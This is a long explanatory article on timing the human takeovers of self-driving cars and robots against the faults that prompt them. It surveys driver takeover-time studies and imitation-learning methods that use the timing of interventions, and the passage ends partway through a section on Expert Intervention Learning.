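# Assigning blame in time when human takeovers arrive late or early

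## Takeovers, faults and the time between them

Many automated systems are supervised by a person who can take control from them. A driver watches a car that steers itself, and an operator stands by a robot arm with a joystick in reach. Software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps on a computer, are often supervised in the same way. The moment when the person takes control is called a takeover, or intervention. Engineers train the next version of the system on takeovers, reasoning that whatever the machine did just before was probably wrong. They also count takeovers, reasoning that a safer machine needs fewer. Both uses depend on how the takeover and the fault behind it are related in time, but the usual log records the takeover to a fraction of a second and does not record when the fault began.

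For example, a car is steering itself round a bend when its steering develops a small constant bias. No alarm sounds, and if nobody acts, the car will leave its lane 4 seconds later. The driver takes control 2.2 seconds after the bias begins, which is 22 steps in a log with ten steps a second.

The figures come from a simulator experiment reported in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020). On a bend with a radius of 80 metres, the researchers added a constant offset to the car's turning rate at a moment they chose. This was a silent failure, meaning that the car neither detected nor announced it. Drivers had to keep the car within the road edges and pulled a paddle behind the wheel to take over. On the line the researchers fitted to the results, the average time left at takeover is 0.33 seconds plus 0.36 times the time available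 when the fault began. With 4 seconds available, drivers therefore take over after about 2.2 seconds on average, with about 1.8 seconds left.

| Step | Time | Event | Marked in the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 s | The steering bias begins (fault onset) | No |
| 10 | 1.0 s | The drift is large enough to notice | No |
| 18 | 1.8 s | The driver decides to act | No |
| 22 | 2.2 s | The driver takes over | Yes |
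| 34 | 3.4 s | Point of no return | No |
| 40 | 4.0 s | The car would have left its lane | No |

Steps 10 and 18 are only plausible guesses, since no instrument in the car detects when a person notices or decides something. Step 34 is a rough estimate. Drivers in the experiment took 0.64 seconds on average to reach their largest turn of the wheel, so a person who took over after about the 3.4-second mark would still be turning it as the car crossed the line.

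The first steps of the fault look almost exactly like good driving, both to the driver and to anyone who reads the log afterwards, because the car drifts slowly at first. A constant error in the turning rate makes the heading error grow in proportion to time, and the sideways drift grow roughly in proportion to time squared. After one second the car has drifted a sixteenth of the way to the edge, and by the takeover about 30 percent.

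The lag is the time from fault onset to takeover, here 22 steps. Much research on drivers measures a different interval. For cases where the car asks the driver to take control, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) measures takeover time from that request to the driver's first deliberate input. This excludes any time between the fault and the request.

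### Four cases in one log

The driver on the bend took over late, meaning after the fault began, though she still had plenty of time to act. If she had instead taken over eight steps before the bias set in, because she disliked the car's speed going into the bend, the takeover would have been early. If she had done the same when no bias was coming, it would have been unnecessary. Early and unnecessary takeovers are both precautionary, because no fault has yet occurred. If she had done nothing while the car drifted, it would have been a missed fault.

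A plain log records whether a human took over at each step. Late, early and unnecessary takeovers look the same in it, and a missed fault doesn't appear unless it ends in a crash. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) point out in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that training data can therefore contain unsafe steps in stretches of driving that nobody interrupted.

Mole and colleagues could classify the takeovers because they had introduced the fault themselves. Drivers took over before the bias began in 2.5 percent of trials. In the remaining trials, they took over before the end 85.6 percent of the time. The other 14.4 percent included some trials in which the bias was too slight to become dangerous within the 15 seconds. Every trial contained a bias, so each premature takeover was early by definition, although the driver had seen nothing wrong. In a trial without a bias, the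 same pull of the paddle would have been unnecessary.

Outside such an experiment, telling an unnecessary takeover from a useful one requires knowing what the machine would have done if left alone. Occasionally someone has run the same tasks with and without supervision. *Body and Soul* (2026) lists 11 tasks that a robot completed alone but failed under an AI supervisor, which intervened in all 11. In one, the supervisor may have mistaken work for a stall when it told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn. Without the solo runs, these would look like hard tasks on which the supervisor tried to help and failed. Even a solo run is imperfect evidence, since a robot can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next by chance.

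The recording itself offers weaker clues. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) look at the expert's first moves after a takeover. The takeover was probably late if the expert begins by undoing the robot's last motion, and it could probably have waited if the robot's controller would have chosen much the same moves. On the bend, a sharp turn back towards the middle of the lane would be a sign that the takeover was late. But when the expert and the controller agree, it is unclear whether the takeover was early or unnecessary, because the robot was still behaving well in both cases.

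Researchers can also ask the person who took over about the timing. Zhu and colleagues had human experts grade each of their takeovers afterwards on a four-point scale: a minor mistake, a serious mistake that would cause a crash within ten steps, a critical state that needed immediate action, or a takeover that came too late. They kept the scale coarse because people are poor at estimating exact delays.

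### Three dates for one fault

On the bend, the fault began at step 0 because the experimenters introduced it then. People who label ordinary recordings have to decide what counts as the start of a fault, and they have used different criteria.

One way to date a fault is from the first unacceptable action. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a benchmark built from recordings of robot failures, marks the start of a failure at the earliest observable moment when the robot's action causes a deviation that matters to the task. For the car, that is step 0, or perhaps step 10 if one reads "observable" strictly.

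Another is the last state from which the system would have recovered alone. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a similar definition. It instructed GPT-5.2, the language model that did the labelling, to mark the start of a failure at the first irreversible mistake, or when the behaviour becomes clearly unrecoverable and nothing is correcting it. A wobble that the machine corrects does not count. In the simulator, the offset never went away, so the car needed its driver from step 0. If the car had instead begun to follow the wrong road marking, and could have found the right one again by itself until step 12, then step 12 would be the last state from which it could recover alone.

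The remaining candidate is the last state from which a human could still prevent harm, the point of no return at step 34.

The gap between the last self-recoverable state and the point of no return can be wide. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replayed failed runs by simulated robots up to a point where each had gone off course, then let different controllers continue from there. In one of their two test suites, controllers that resumed their own failed runs finished the task in 15 to 20 percent of attempts, while other controllers starting from the same states finished it in 58 to 70 percent. The first figure is low partly because the researchers drew the states from those controllers' own failures, and the rescuers were other machines, not people. Still, some controllers could recover from many states that others could not.

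The choice of date changes the lag and can change its sign. The takeover at step 22 came 22 steps after the first unacceptable action (step 0), 10 steps after the last self-recoverable state (step 12), and 12 steps before the point of no return (step 34). An engineer repairing the steering wants step 0, while an investigator asking whether the driver was attentive enough will care more about step 34. The term "fault onset" is best kept for the start of the behaviour that made a takeover necessary, which on the bend is step 0.

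Definitions of onset often depend on hindsight too. Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *ProTracer*, date a failure to the earliest deviation from which the robot never recovered, so a fumbled grasp followed by a successful retry has no onset. In one recording, the gripper opens too soon at 13.7 seconds, while the scene still looks normal, and the spill becomes visible only at 16.4 seconds. They also explain that a live detector's first alarm is a poor guide to onset, because a sensitive detector fires at brief wobbles and an insensitive one fires after the damage is visible. Their definition is hard to apply to supervised systems because it requires a run that went on to fail. When a human takeover prevents the failure, nobody can observe whether the robot would have recovered on its own.

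Some researchers avoid identifying when a fault occurred. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) addresses only whether a run will fail and how soon a detector can recognize this, because identifying the faulty step would require hand-written criteria for each task. For software agents, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) places the fault at the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Testing this requires replaying the run with that step changed.

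### What a learning system works with

A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. On the bend, it turns a camera image and a speed into a steering angle. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions. In reinforcement learning the system also receives a reward at each step, a number that is higher when things go well, and it adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as it can over time. Future rewards usually count for less. A reward *t* steps ahead has the weight γ<sup>*t*</sup>, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. If the only reward is a penalty at the takeover, 22 steps after the onset, then at the onset that penalty has about 80 percent of its full weight when γ is 0.99, and about 10 percent when γ is 0.9.

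The value of a state, V(*s*), is the discounted reward to expect from there on. Q(*s*, *a*) is the same expectation after taking a particular action *a* first, and the advantage of the action is the difference:

A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

An action has a negative advantage when it is worse than the policy's average in that state, so the advantage depends on whose policy supplies the average. If a car always steers with the bias, its advantage is zero when measured against its own policy, but negative from step 0 when measured against a competent driver's. Deciding which of the 22 steps are to blame for the takeover is a problem of credit assignment.

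A good estimate of value at every step would hint at when trouble began, because the value would fall. *RoboValue* (2026) tests estimators on this by taking the peak before the steepest decline as the estimated onset and measuring its distance from the true onset. A model can detect an error and still misplace its beginning. Human supervisors seem to respond to the decline rather than to its start. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot and found that they took over after value had stalled or dropped over several steps. Compared with the best available action, the robot's action at the moment of takeover was hardly worse than its actions at other times.

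### Why copying the recovery is not enough

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy examples of what a human did, without using a reward. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, the human demonstrates the whole task. The learner runs into trouble when a small mistake takes it into states that the demonstrations didn't cover. Takeovers seem to remedy this, because they show what a human does in those states.

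A takeover shows the learner what to do only from that point onwards. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that veers off its path while the expert waits to take over until just before it hits a tree. The robot learns to avoid hitting trees but may learn nothing about staying on the path. On the bend, a learner that copies the driver from step 22 gets good examples of steering back from near the edge, but none of what to do at step 0.

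Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large and construct a small example to show how. From a starting point, the machine can go left, into a trouble spot where the human takes over and demonstrates the way out, or right, where there is no trouble. A learner that copies the demonstrations learns the way out, but its data doesn't cover the starting point. A policy that goes left and recovers therefore makes no copying errors, and neither does one that goes right, so the learner has no reason to prefer going right.

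Something similar happened with a real one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn. When it learned only from the human's recoveries, it stopped hitting the walls after 223 samples of human control, but it wove from side to side, and its steering was about twice as jerky as the human's. A version that also learned from when the human did and did not step in needed 311 samples, and its steering was much closer to the human's in smoothness.

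Zhu and colleagues found that later takeovers trained a simulated humanoid less well, even though they show the policy how to recover from worse states. They used a programmed expert and three equally large sets of takeovers. The average reward after training was 4,165 with little delay, 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with long delay. Stepping in too soon also wastes the human's time on demonstrating what the machine can already do. In a simulated drawer-opening task, Zhao and colleagues held the amount of expert data fixed and changed only when the expert took over. Success after training was 42 percent when the expert took over immediately and 78 percent when the expert waited until step 80.

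### One takeover, and a count of them

After a takeover, a learner has to infer which of the surrounding steps to blame. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) considers a minimal version of this problem, in which the human has only an emergency stop and demonstrates nothing, so the learner gets only the place and time of the stop. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) adopts a common assumption from earlier work on driving, that bad states begin shortly before the takeover, because people need time to react, and last until shortly before the human hands back control. For the car on the bend, "shortly" would have to mean 22 steps. If the takeover was unnecessary, the learner should not blame any of the steps.

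An evaluator with a count of takeovers has a different problem, and can ignore the exact steps. If each fault leads to one takeover at most, then

takeovers = faults − missed faults + precautionary takeovers

and the count equals the number of faults only when the two kinds of error happen to cancel. Imagine a car that develops ten faults in a month. A nervous supervisor misses one and adds six precautionary takeovers, for a total of 15. A relaxed one misses three and adds one, for a total of 8. The car is the same in both cases.

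Supervisors also change from month to month. Zhu and colleagues describe an intervention threshold, the amount of accumulated error that a person tolerates before stepping in. They raise it during their experiments because they assume that people come to trust a policy as it improves. If supervisors do behave this way, takeovers become rarer partly because the machine makes fewer errors and partly because the person tolerates more of them.

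## How late and how early people take over

On the bend, the driver's lag was 2.2 seconds. Researchers have published hundreds of takeover times for other drivers and situations, but few of these are measured from the fault, as a lag is. Most experiments measure from a warning or from something the driver can see. In the few that measure from the fault, people took longer to catch milder faults. Many takeovers on ordinary roads happen without a fault.

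### Takeover times after a warning or a visible event

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments, nearly all in driving simulators, with 4,556 participants in total. The experiments yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers in each condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that used a 60-second countdown as the takeover request. Individual times varied more where the average was longer, with a correlation of 0.82 between average and standard deviation.

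Much of the variation in takeover time depends on how much time the driver has. In experiments that compared a long time budget with a short one, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average with the long one. Across all the experiments, takeover times averaged 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations, such as a collision less than eight seconds away, and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds, while a visual task that left the hands free added 0.29 seconds. Drivers were a second faster the second time they had to take over, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. Age made no consistent difference.

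Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of the time budget with a distinction from research on braking, between how fast drivers can act and how fast they are motivated to act. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors, shift in their seats and work out what is going on before they take over. A long takeover time is therefore poor evidence that a driver wasn't paying attention.

The analysis covers only experiments that measured from a request or from a critical event on the road, so none of these figures is a lag, which starts when the automated car first does something wrong. If a car drifts for three seconds before it warns the driver, and she then takes 2.7 seconds to respond, the lag is 5.7 seconds. When the measurement starts at a visible event, the takeover time can instead overstate the lag. Suppose a stopped car comes into view ten seconds ahead, when the automated car doesn't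 need to brake yet. A driver who takes over three seconds later has a takeover time of three seconds, but she acted before the automated car did anything wrong.

The averages also leave out many early takeovers and missed faults. Zhang and colleagues excluded experiments in which the hazard and the takeover request came at different times, because it was unclear which one drivers had responded to. In one such experiment, drivers could see the obstacle three seconds before the request, so they could take over early. Drivers who never responded have no takeover time, and leaving them out makes the averages too short.

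### The lag after a silent steering fault

Mole and colleagues could measure lags directly because they chose when each fault began. Their drivers were 20 students and staff at the University of Leeds, one of whom they later excluded. Each driver sat in a fixed simulator with both hands resting on a wheel that moved by itself. The car followed a bend at 8 metres a second, about 18 miles an hour, on a road three metres wide. The "automation" was a recording of a skilled driver's steering. Between five and nine seconds into each 15-second trial, the fault, a steering bias, faded in over half a second to avoid a jolt that would reveal it.

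F measures the severity of each fault as the time the car would take to leave the road if nobody acted. Drivers met four severities repeatedly, with F at 2.23, 4.68, 7.12 and 9.55 seconds. In the most severe, the car stopped turning and went straight. The researchers mixed in 24 other faults, with F as high as 19.51 seconds, to keep drivers from memorizing a few patterns. Each driver completed 192 trials, and in half of them also had to listen for target letters in a stream of spoken letters.

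The lag is F minus the time left at takeover, which averages 0.33 + 0.36F on the researchers' fitted line:

lag = F − (0.33 + 0.36F) = 0.64F − 0.33

| F, time until the car leaves the road | Average lag | Lag in about two-thirds of takeovers | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 0.7 to 1.4 s | 1.1 s |
| 4 s | 2.2 s | 1.7 to 2.8 s | 1.8 s |
| 6 s | 3.5 s | 2.8 to 4.3 s | 2.5 s |
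| 8 s | 4.8 s | 3.8 to 5.8 s | 3.2 s |

The ranges in the third column are approximate. They are based on an assumed standard deviation of 30 percent of the average time left, which is typical of the researchers' predictions for drivers without the listening task.

Drivers take over later when a fault is milder, but with more time left. For each extra second that a fault allows, they take over about 0.64 seconds later and have about 0.36 seconds more left. In a log with ten steps a second, the average takeover comes 11 steps after the most severe fault in the table and 48 steps after the mildest. A mild fault therefore leaves many more faulty steps in the log before the takeover.

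The formula gives an impossible lag of zero when F is about half a second, though the experiment included no fault with an F below 2.23 seconds. For the mildest faults, where F is 19.51, it predicts a lag of about 12 seconds, but no trial lasted more than ten seconds after the bias began. The researchers' statistical model allowed for takeovers cut off by the end of the trial, but the formula's predictions for these faults are still partly extrapolation. The formula also describes only one kind of fault, a constant steering bias on a bend at low speed.

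Individual takeovers vary widely around the average. About 61 percent of the variability in the predictions came from the same driver responding differently from one trial to the next, and about 35 percent came from differences between drivers. The rest was uncertainty in the estimates. Measuring and correcting for each supervisor's average lag would therefore remove only about a third of the variability. The listening task had a smaller effect. It left drivers with about 0.1 seconds less at takeover and made their timing about 10 percent more variable.

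### Why mild faults take longer to catch

The results fall between two extremes: a fixed reaction time, which would make the lag the same for every fault, and waiting until a fixed time remained, which would make the time left the same. Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers may respond to accumulated error, so that a small error over a long time counts as much as a large error over a short time.

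A rough calculation shows why such a rule would make the lag grow with F. Suppose the driver adds up the car's heading error from moment to moment and acts when the total reaches a threshold. That total multiplied by the car's speed is the distance the car has drifted sideways, so the driver acts once the car has covered a fixed share of the distance to the edge. Since the drift grows with the square of time, this happens at the same fraction of F for every fault. On the fitted line, however, the fraction rises slowly, from 0.49 when F is 2.2 seconds to 0.60 when F is 8 seconds.

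The calculation also shows that the idea is hard to test with this kind of fault, because a driver who added nothing up and acted when the car reached a certain distance from the middle of the lane would take over at exactly the same moments.

*Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021) compared an accumulation model of braking times with a lognormal curve. The model uses looming, which is how quickly the car ahead grows in the driver's view. The difference between the looming the driver sees and what the driver expects builds up, with some random noise, until it crosses a threshold and the driver brakes. The model matched the observed braking times more closely than the curve did, with a divergence of 0.06 against 0.15. This is modest support, because the researchers tuned the model to the same experiment, and it has three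 adjustable numbers to the curve's two.

Drivers on real roads also seem to compare the car's behaviour with what a person would do. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars that steer and control their speed under supervision. They fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then used it to simulate how a person would have driven during each second before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the automated car closed in on the vehicle ahead faster than the simulated person would have.

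The odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second were about 20 percent higher for each increase of 0.01 per second in this excess looming. But the measure hardly improved predictions of when drivers would take over, raising the score from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Drivers may be reacting to the gap between the car's braking and their own, or just to how fast the car is closing in.

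### Silent failures in traffic

During a slow drift, the driver sees no single moment when something goes wrong. In traffic there often is one, such as when brake lights come on ahead, and a missing alarm then seems to delay drivers less. McDonald and colleagues put 64 drivers in a simulated convoy at 65 miles an hour. After five miles, the car in front either braked or changed lanes to reveal a stalled car. Half the drivers received an alarm.

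Median takeover times were longer without the alarm in every condition, but the difference was not statistically significant. Urgency had a much clearer effect. The researchers call their results a best case for silent failures, because they had told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused on the drive. They also excluded 11 of the 256 drives because those drives ended in crashes, so the results omit some of the worst responses.

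Alambeigi and McDonald (2023), in *A Bayesian Regression Analysis of the Effects of Alert Presence*, varied the same factors in a simulator. They found that silent failures, which give the driver no alert, lengthened takeover times only slightly on average. The effects were larger after the takeover, when drivers who had received no alert came closer to a collision and manoeuvred more sharply, so a log of takeover times alone would greatly understate the danger of silent failures.

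People sometimes miss silent failures. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, Yan and colleagues showed 48 drivers six hazards each that the simulated car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Drivers didn't take over in 32 of the 218 events analysed, about 15 percent. Some sign of each hazard was visible at least eight seconds ahead, yet the average takeover came 1.1 seconds before the end of the event. Drivers acted about a second earlier when they could see the hazard itself than when they had to infer it from something hiding it. They acted about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day.

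Lags on a real road can be much shorter. *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, by Witt, Raisch and colleagues, describes a BMW study on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona. While the participant drove hands-free, a trained safety driver in the passenger seat secretly triggered a drift towards the hard shoulder. The researchers timed each response from the start of the sideways movement, which is close to fault onset. The 18 drivers with usable videos reacted in 0.42 to 1.44 seconds. These times are similar to the lags that Mole and colleagues' formula gives for severe faults, and these drifts were also sudden.

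Drivers reacted more slowly to the drift without a warning, even though it always came second and practice should have made them faster. The order may therefore have hidden part of the delay caused by the missing warning. The safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was attentive and no other vehicles were close by, so the figures show how fast people can react under good conditions. Even so, several cars drifted far enough to put a wheel over the line.

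Wang and Zhou's recordings also show that the logged moment of takeover is slightly imprecise. In 65.6 percent of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system recorded that it had disengaged. The median difference was only 0.08 seconds, about one step in a log with ten steps a second, which hardly matters compared with a lag of two to five seconds.

The danger often keeps growing after the takeover. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, the time until two vehicles would meet if neither changed speed. In 78.5 percent of the 2,031 cases where the car was still closing in on the one ahead at disengagement, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. These drivers didn't necessarily act too late, because a gap keeps shrinking until the car has braked enough. But a method that dated the fault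 to the most dangerous moment would often choose a step when the human was already driving.

### Takeovers before or without a fault

Experiments on silent failures provide little data on early takeovers because researchers usually remove them. Mole and colleagues dropped the 2.5 percent of trials in which the driver took over before the bias began. Wang, Yan and colleagues classed any takeover outside the roughly ten-second window around a hazard as an error and let the drive continue. Both decisions make sense in a study of how people respond to faults. But the 2.5 percent figure is weak evidence about ordinary supervision, because Mole and colleagues' drivers knew their only task was to keep the car within the road edges, with no route to follow and no traffic to worry about.

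On ordinary roads, drivers start far more takeovers than their cars request, according to earlier studies cited in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024). Some of the evidence comes from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology fleet whose cameras and sensors recorded 122 drivers over 511,000 miles. Gershon and colleagues used these recordings to study 428 disengagements of Cadillac's Super Cruise system by 14 drivers. They sorted the drivers' reasons into strategy (such as following a route), manoeuvres, and moment-to-moment control. Yang and colleagues classified 739 takeovers by 16 Cadillac and Tesla drivers as normal, braking, accelerating or evasive.

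*Driver Glance Classification In-the-wild* (2020) uses a set of Tesla disengagements from the same fleet to train software that tracks where drivers look. Drivers began all of these takeovers in non-critical situations. Schwager and colleagues point out, though, that the fleet data doesn't include the drivers' own reasons for taking over, so researchers had to infer them from video and vehicle signals.

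Wang and Zhou's larger collection gives a clearer idea of how many takeovers are planned. They labelled 4,192 of the 16,446 takeovers as turns, 2,581 as lane changes and 3,090 as stops for traffic lights, stop signs and the like. Together these make up 60 percent of the total. Most of them were probably unrelated to any fault, because the driver was making a turn, lane change or stop that the system didn't handle. Another 38 percent happened while the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle, and the remaining 254 were unusual or unclear.

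A learning system that blamed the steps before every takeover in this collection would be wrong more than half the time. Simple rules based on steering and turn signals were not enough to filter out the planned manoeuvres, so reviewers had to watch the full videos. When the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the two sets of labels agreed in 79.4 percent of cases.

Even after filtering, most takeovers were undramatic. Wang and Zhou screened takeovers above walking pace for signs of danger. Time to collision fell below two seconds in 142 (about 4 percent) of the 3,662 with a usable reading of the vehicle ahead. Some of the others may have been calm because the driver took over early enough. Wang and Zhou note that their recordings cannot show what would have happened if the system had stayed in control.

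To find out why drivers intervene, Schwager and colleagues had seventeen Porsche employees commute for a week in cars that controlled their own speed while the driver steered. The drivers recorded a spoken explanation after each intervention. The study logged 3,335 interventions over 4,334 kilometres, or one every 1.7 minutes. Not all of these were takeovers, because some only changed the set speed and left the system in control.

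| Reason for the intervention | Share, weighting each driver equally |
|---|---|
| The driver preferred different behaviour | 53.7% |
| Traffic that the system was not designed to handle | 27.7% |
| Wrong map, traffic-sign or sensor information | 12.3% |
| Accidental, unknown or other | 6.0% |

Only the interventions prompted by wrong information, about one in eight, clearly involve an error by the system. In more than half the cases, the car was behaving as its designers intended and the driver wanted something else, most often to go faster. Roughly a fifth of all interventions made the car exceed the speed limit on a straight road. If the system treated each of these as evidence of a fault, it would learn to break the speed limit.

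Preferences also differed from person to person. Six of the 17 drivers made over 80 percent of the interventions to delay slowing down for a lower speed limit. Slowing down earlier than the owner likes is a mistake if the system is meant to adapt to its owner, but not if it is meant to learn to drive safely and legally.

Drivers sometimes take over as a precaution. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 people who used Tesla's driver-assistance systems. These drivers took over when the car behaved strangely, such as when it steered erratically or ran a red light, but also when they expected it to fail or thought it couldn't handle bad weather or an unusual road. When a driver takes over because they correctly expect a failure, they prevent the only event that could have confirmed their prediction.

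How often people take over early also depends on how the system behaves while they watch. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues took eight professional driving assessors through real traffic jams in the Netherlands. The assessors sat in the back at dummy controls and supervised a simulated automated system, while a human driver behind a partition drove the car. They received 88 takeover requests and took over another 43 times without one. Unrequested takeovers were especially frequent with experimenters who let situations escalate, for example by allowing a large gap to open to the car in front. People may therefore take over early more often when a system asks for help later, even if it drives no worse.

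### Trust, experience and trained supervisors

Experience with a system can make people take over later or earlier. In pre-tests, Schwager and colleagues found that drivers new to the speed-control system were more cautious with it and had to get used to it before they corrected it to suit their own style. Experience may therefore change why people take over as well as how often, with fewer takeovers out of caution and more out of preference.

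Relying on a system can also lead drivers to look away from the road. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022) reviews a study by Morando and colleagues of Tesla drivers' glances around the time they disengaged Autopilot. With Autopilot on, the average glance was 0.3 seconds longer than in manual driving, and the share of glances longer than two seconds was more than five times as high. If a fault begins just as the driver looks away for two seconds, the delay before takeover includes those two seconds.

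But higher trust doesn't always mean later takeovers. Wang, Yan and colleagues tested displays that projected information onto the driver's view of the road. Drivers who saw the car's planned path trusted it more than drivers with no display. Boxes around the objects the car had detected made drivers more aware of the situation. In the final statistical models, awareness helped predict whether and how early drivers took over, but trust was not among the predictors. A display that raises trust may do little harm if it also helps drivers notice what the car has missed.

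The BMW study suggests that mistaken beliefs about a system needn't slow people's reactions in the short run. Some participants, more often newcomers, said afterwards that the car, not they, had been responsible for the driving. All of them still grabbed the wheel quickly when the car drifted. Reaction times did not differ significantly between newcomers and frequent users of such systems, but with only 18 drivers the study could have detected only a large difference.

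Practice with faults has a clearer effect than practice with the system, and it makes many laboratory figures too optimistic. The drivers in Mole and colleagues' study met a steering bias in every 15-second trial, so they knew something was about to go wrong. The researchers cite an estimate that drivers are about a second slower when they don't expect to have to take over. When they added that second to their model and applied it to cars that stop steering on typical British bends, the model predicted that the car would leave its lane in more than 75 percent of cases. The bends were a rural one, where F is 1.6 seconds, and a motorway one, where F is 2.7 seconds. Only the motorway figure is within the range of faults the researchers had tested.

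Other features of simulators can make takeovers slower. Zhang and colleagues note that people may feel little danger in a simulator and so have less reason to hurry. Mole and colleagues' simulator lacked the motion and engine noise that might help a driver notice a fault. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite earlier work in which drivers responded faster on real roads than in simulators. Liang and colleagues compare the simulator average of 2.72 seconds with the 1.14 seconds they calculated from manufacturers' reports on real test cars, and they advise caution in applying simulator results to practice. But part of that gap may arise because the people who supervise test cars do it as a job.

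Safety drivers, the trained employees who supervise self-driving cars during tests, should take over faster than most participants in these experiments because they expect faults and their job is to watch for them. Training may also make them step in sooner. The nearest comparison is the Dutch assessors, who kept scanning the traffic even though the system would officially have allowed them to stop watching. They described taking over in advance to keep traffic flowing and avoid conflicts. A log from supervisors like these would probably contain shorter lags than the simulator formula predicts, and more takeovers before any fault.

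Long shifts could reduce this advantage. A safety driver may supervise for hours without meeting a serious fault, whereas the injected-fault experiments packed their faults into short sessions. None of those experiments tested trained safety drivers on silent faults. A developer that needs to know its own supervisors' lag would have to measure it, for example by triggering harmless faults at unpredictable times during normal shifts and recording when each one began.

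## Blaming a fixed stretch before the takeover

When the supervisor's lag is unknown, a learning method must still handle the steps before each takeover somehow. The simplest methods split the recording at the takeover and label the pieces by their position. They differ mainly in how they treat the pre-takeover window, which is the robot's last few steps before the human takes over.

### Learning only from the human's actions

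*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) does not use a fixed window before the takeover. It is a variant of DAgger, a 2011 algorithm in which a human supplies the right action for states that the learner's own policy visits. In one common form of DAgger, a weighted coin toss decides at every step whether the human or the learner controls the car. This can feel to the human like lag in the controls and can make their steering worse. HG-DAgger instead lets the human take control when the car seems unsafe, keep it for as long as necessary and then hand it back. Only the human's actions during these recoveries go into the training data.

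Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road where the learner had to weave between parked cars about 30 metres apart. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the policy trained with HG-DAgger never collided or left the road in about 5,000 steps. A policy trained with DAgger collided once and left the road once, and one trained by behaviour cloning collided once and left the road six times. The researchers warn that this is too little driving to be statistically convincing.

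Kelly and colleagues used the moment of takeover only to estimate where the policy is unsafe. The policy was a group of neural networks, and the researchers recorded how much the networks disagreed at each takeover, as a measure of doubt. They averaged the last quarter of these records to get a threshold. In simulation, the trained policy collided about 12 times as often per metre when started from states above the threshold as from states below it. But when a takeover is late, the disagreement is recorded after the car is already well into a fault. If disagreement rises as the car drifts, the threshold will be too high, and the early part of the fault will count as safe. Kelly and colleagues say the method is unsuitable where the human cannot quickly recognize and react to danger.

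HG-DAgger ignores everything the robot did, so it never blames a good step, but it also cannot learn that the 22 steps before the takeover on the bend were bad or that the hundreds before those were good. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) add that a policy retrained without its own earlier steps can change a great deal from one round to the next and start making new mistakes. They therefore trained on equal numbers of human and robot steps. This keeps the policy steadier, but the learner also copies the faulty steps included in the robot's data.

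### Marking the last steps as bad

Expert Intervention Learning uses the timing of a takeover as well as the human's actions. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues introduced it in 2020 in *Learning from Interventions*, and their later journal article added proofs and an experiment with an inconsistent expert. Spencer and colleagues assume that the human regards a region of state and action combinations as "good enough". While the robot stays in this region, the human doesn't intervene, even if they would have driven differently. As soon as the robot leaves it, the human takes over and brings the robot back.

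The learner gives each action *a* in each state *s* a cost, C(*s*, *a*), and always picks the action with the lowest cost. A threshold B separates good enough from bad. Training adjusts the costs to satisfy three kinds of constraint, with a penalty for each violation:

| Part of the recording | Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's steps before the window | C(*s*, *a*) ≤ B | max(0, C(*s*, *a*) − B) |
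| Robot's steps in the window | C(*s*, *a*) > B | max(0, B − C(*s*, *a*)) |
| Human's steps | C(*s*, *a*) < C(*s*, *a*′) for every other action *a*′ | sum over *a*′ of max(0, C(*s*, *a*) − C(*s*, *a*′)) |

The total loss is the first two penalties plus λ times the third, where λ sets the weight given to copying the human. The researchers set B to 0 and λ to 1. After each round of driving, they added the new data to the old and trained on all of it.

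Suppose the cost of steering with the bias on the bend is currently −0.4. If the step falls in the window, the penalty is 0.4, and training raises the cost towards zero. If the step falls before the window, the penalty is zero and doesn't change the cost.

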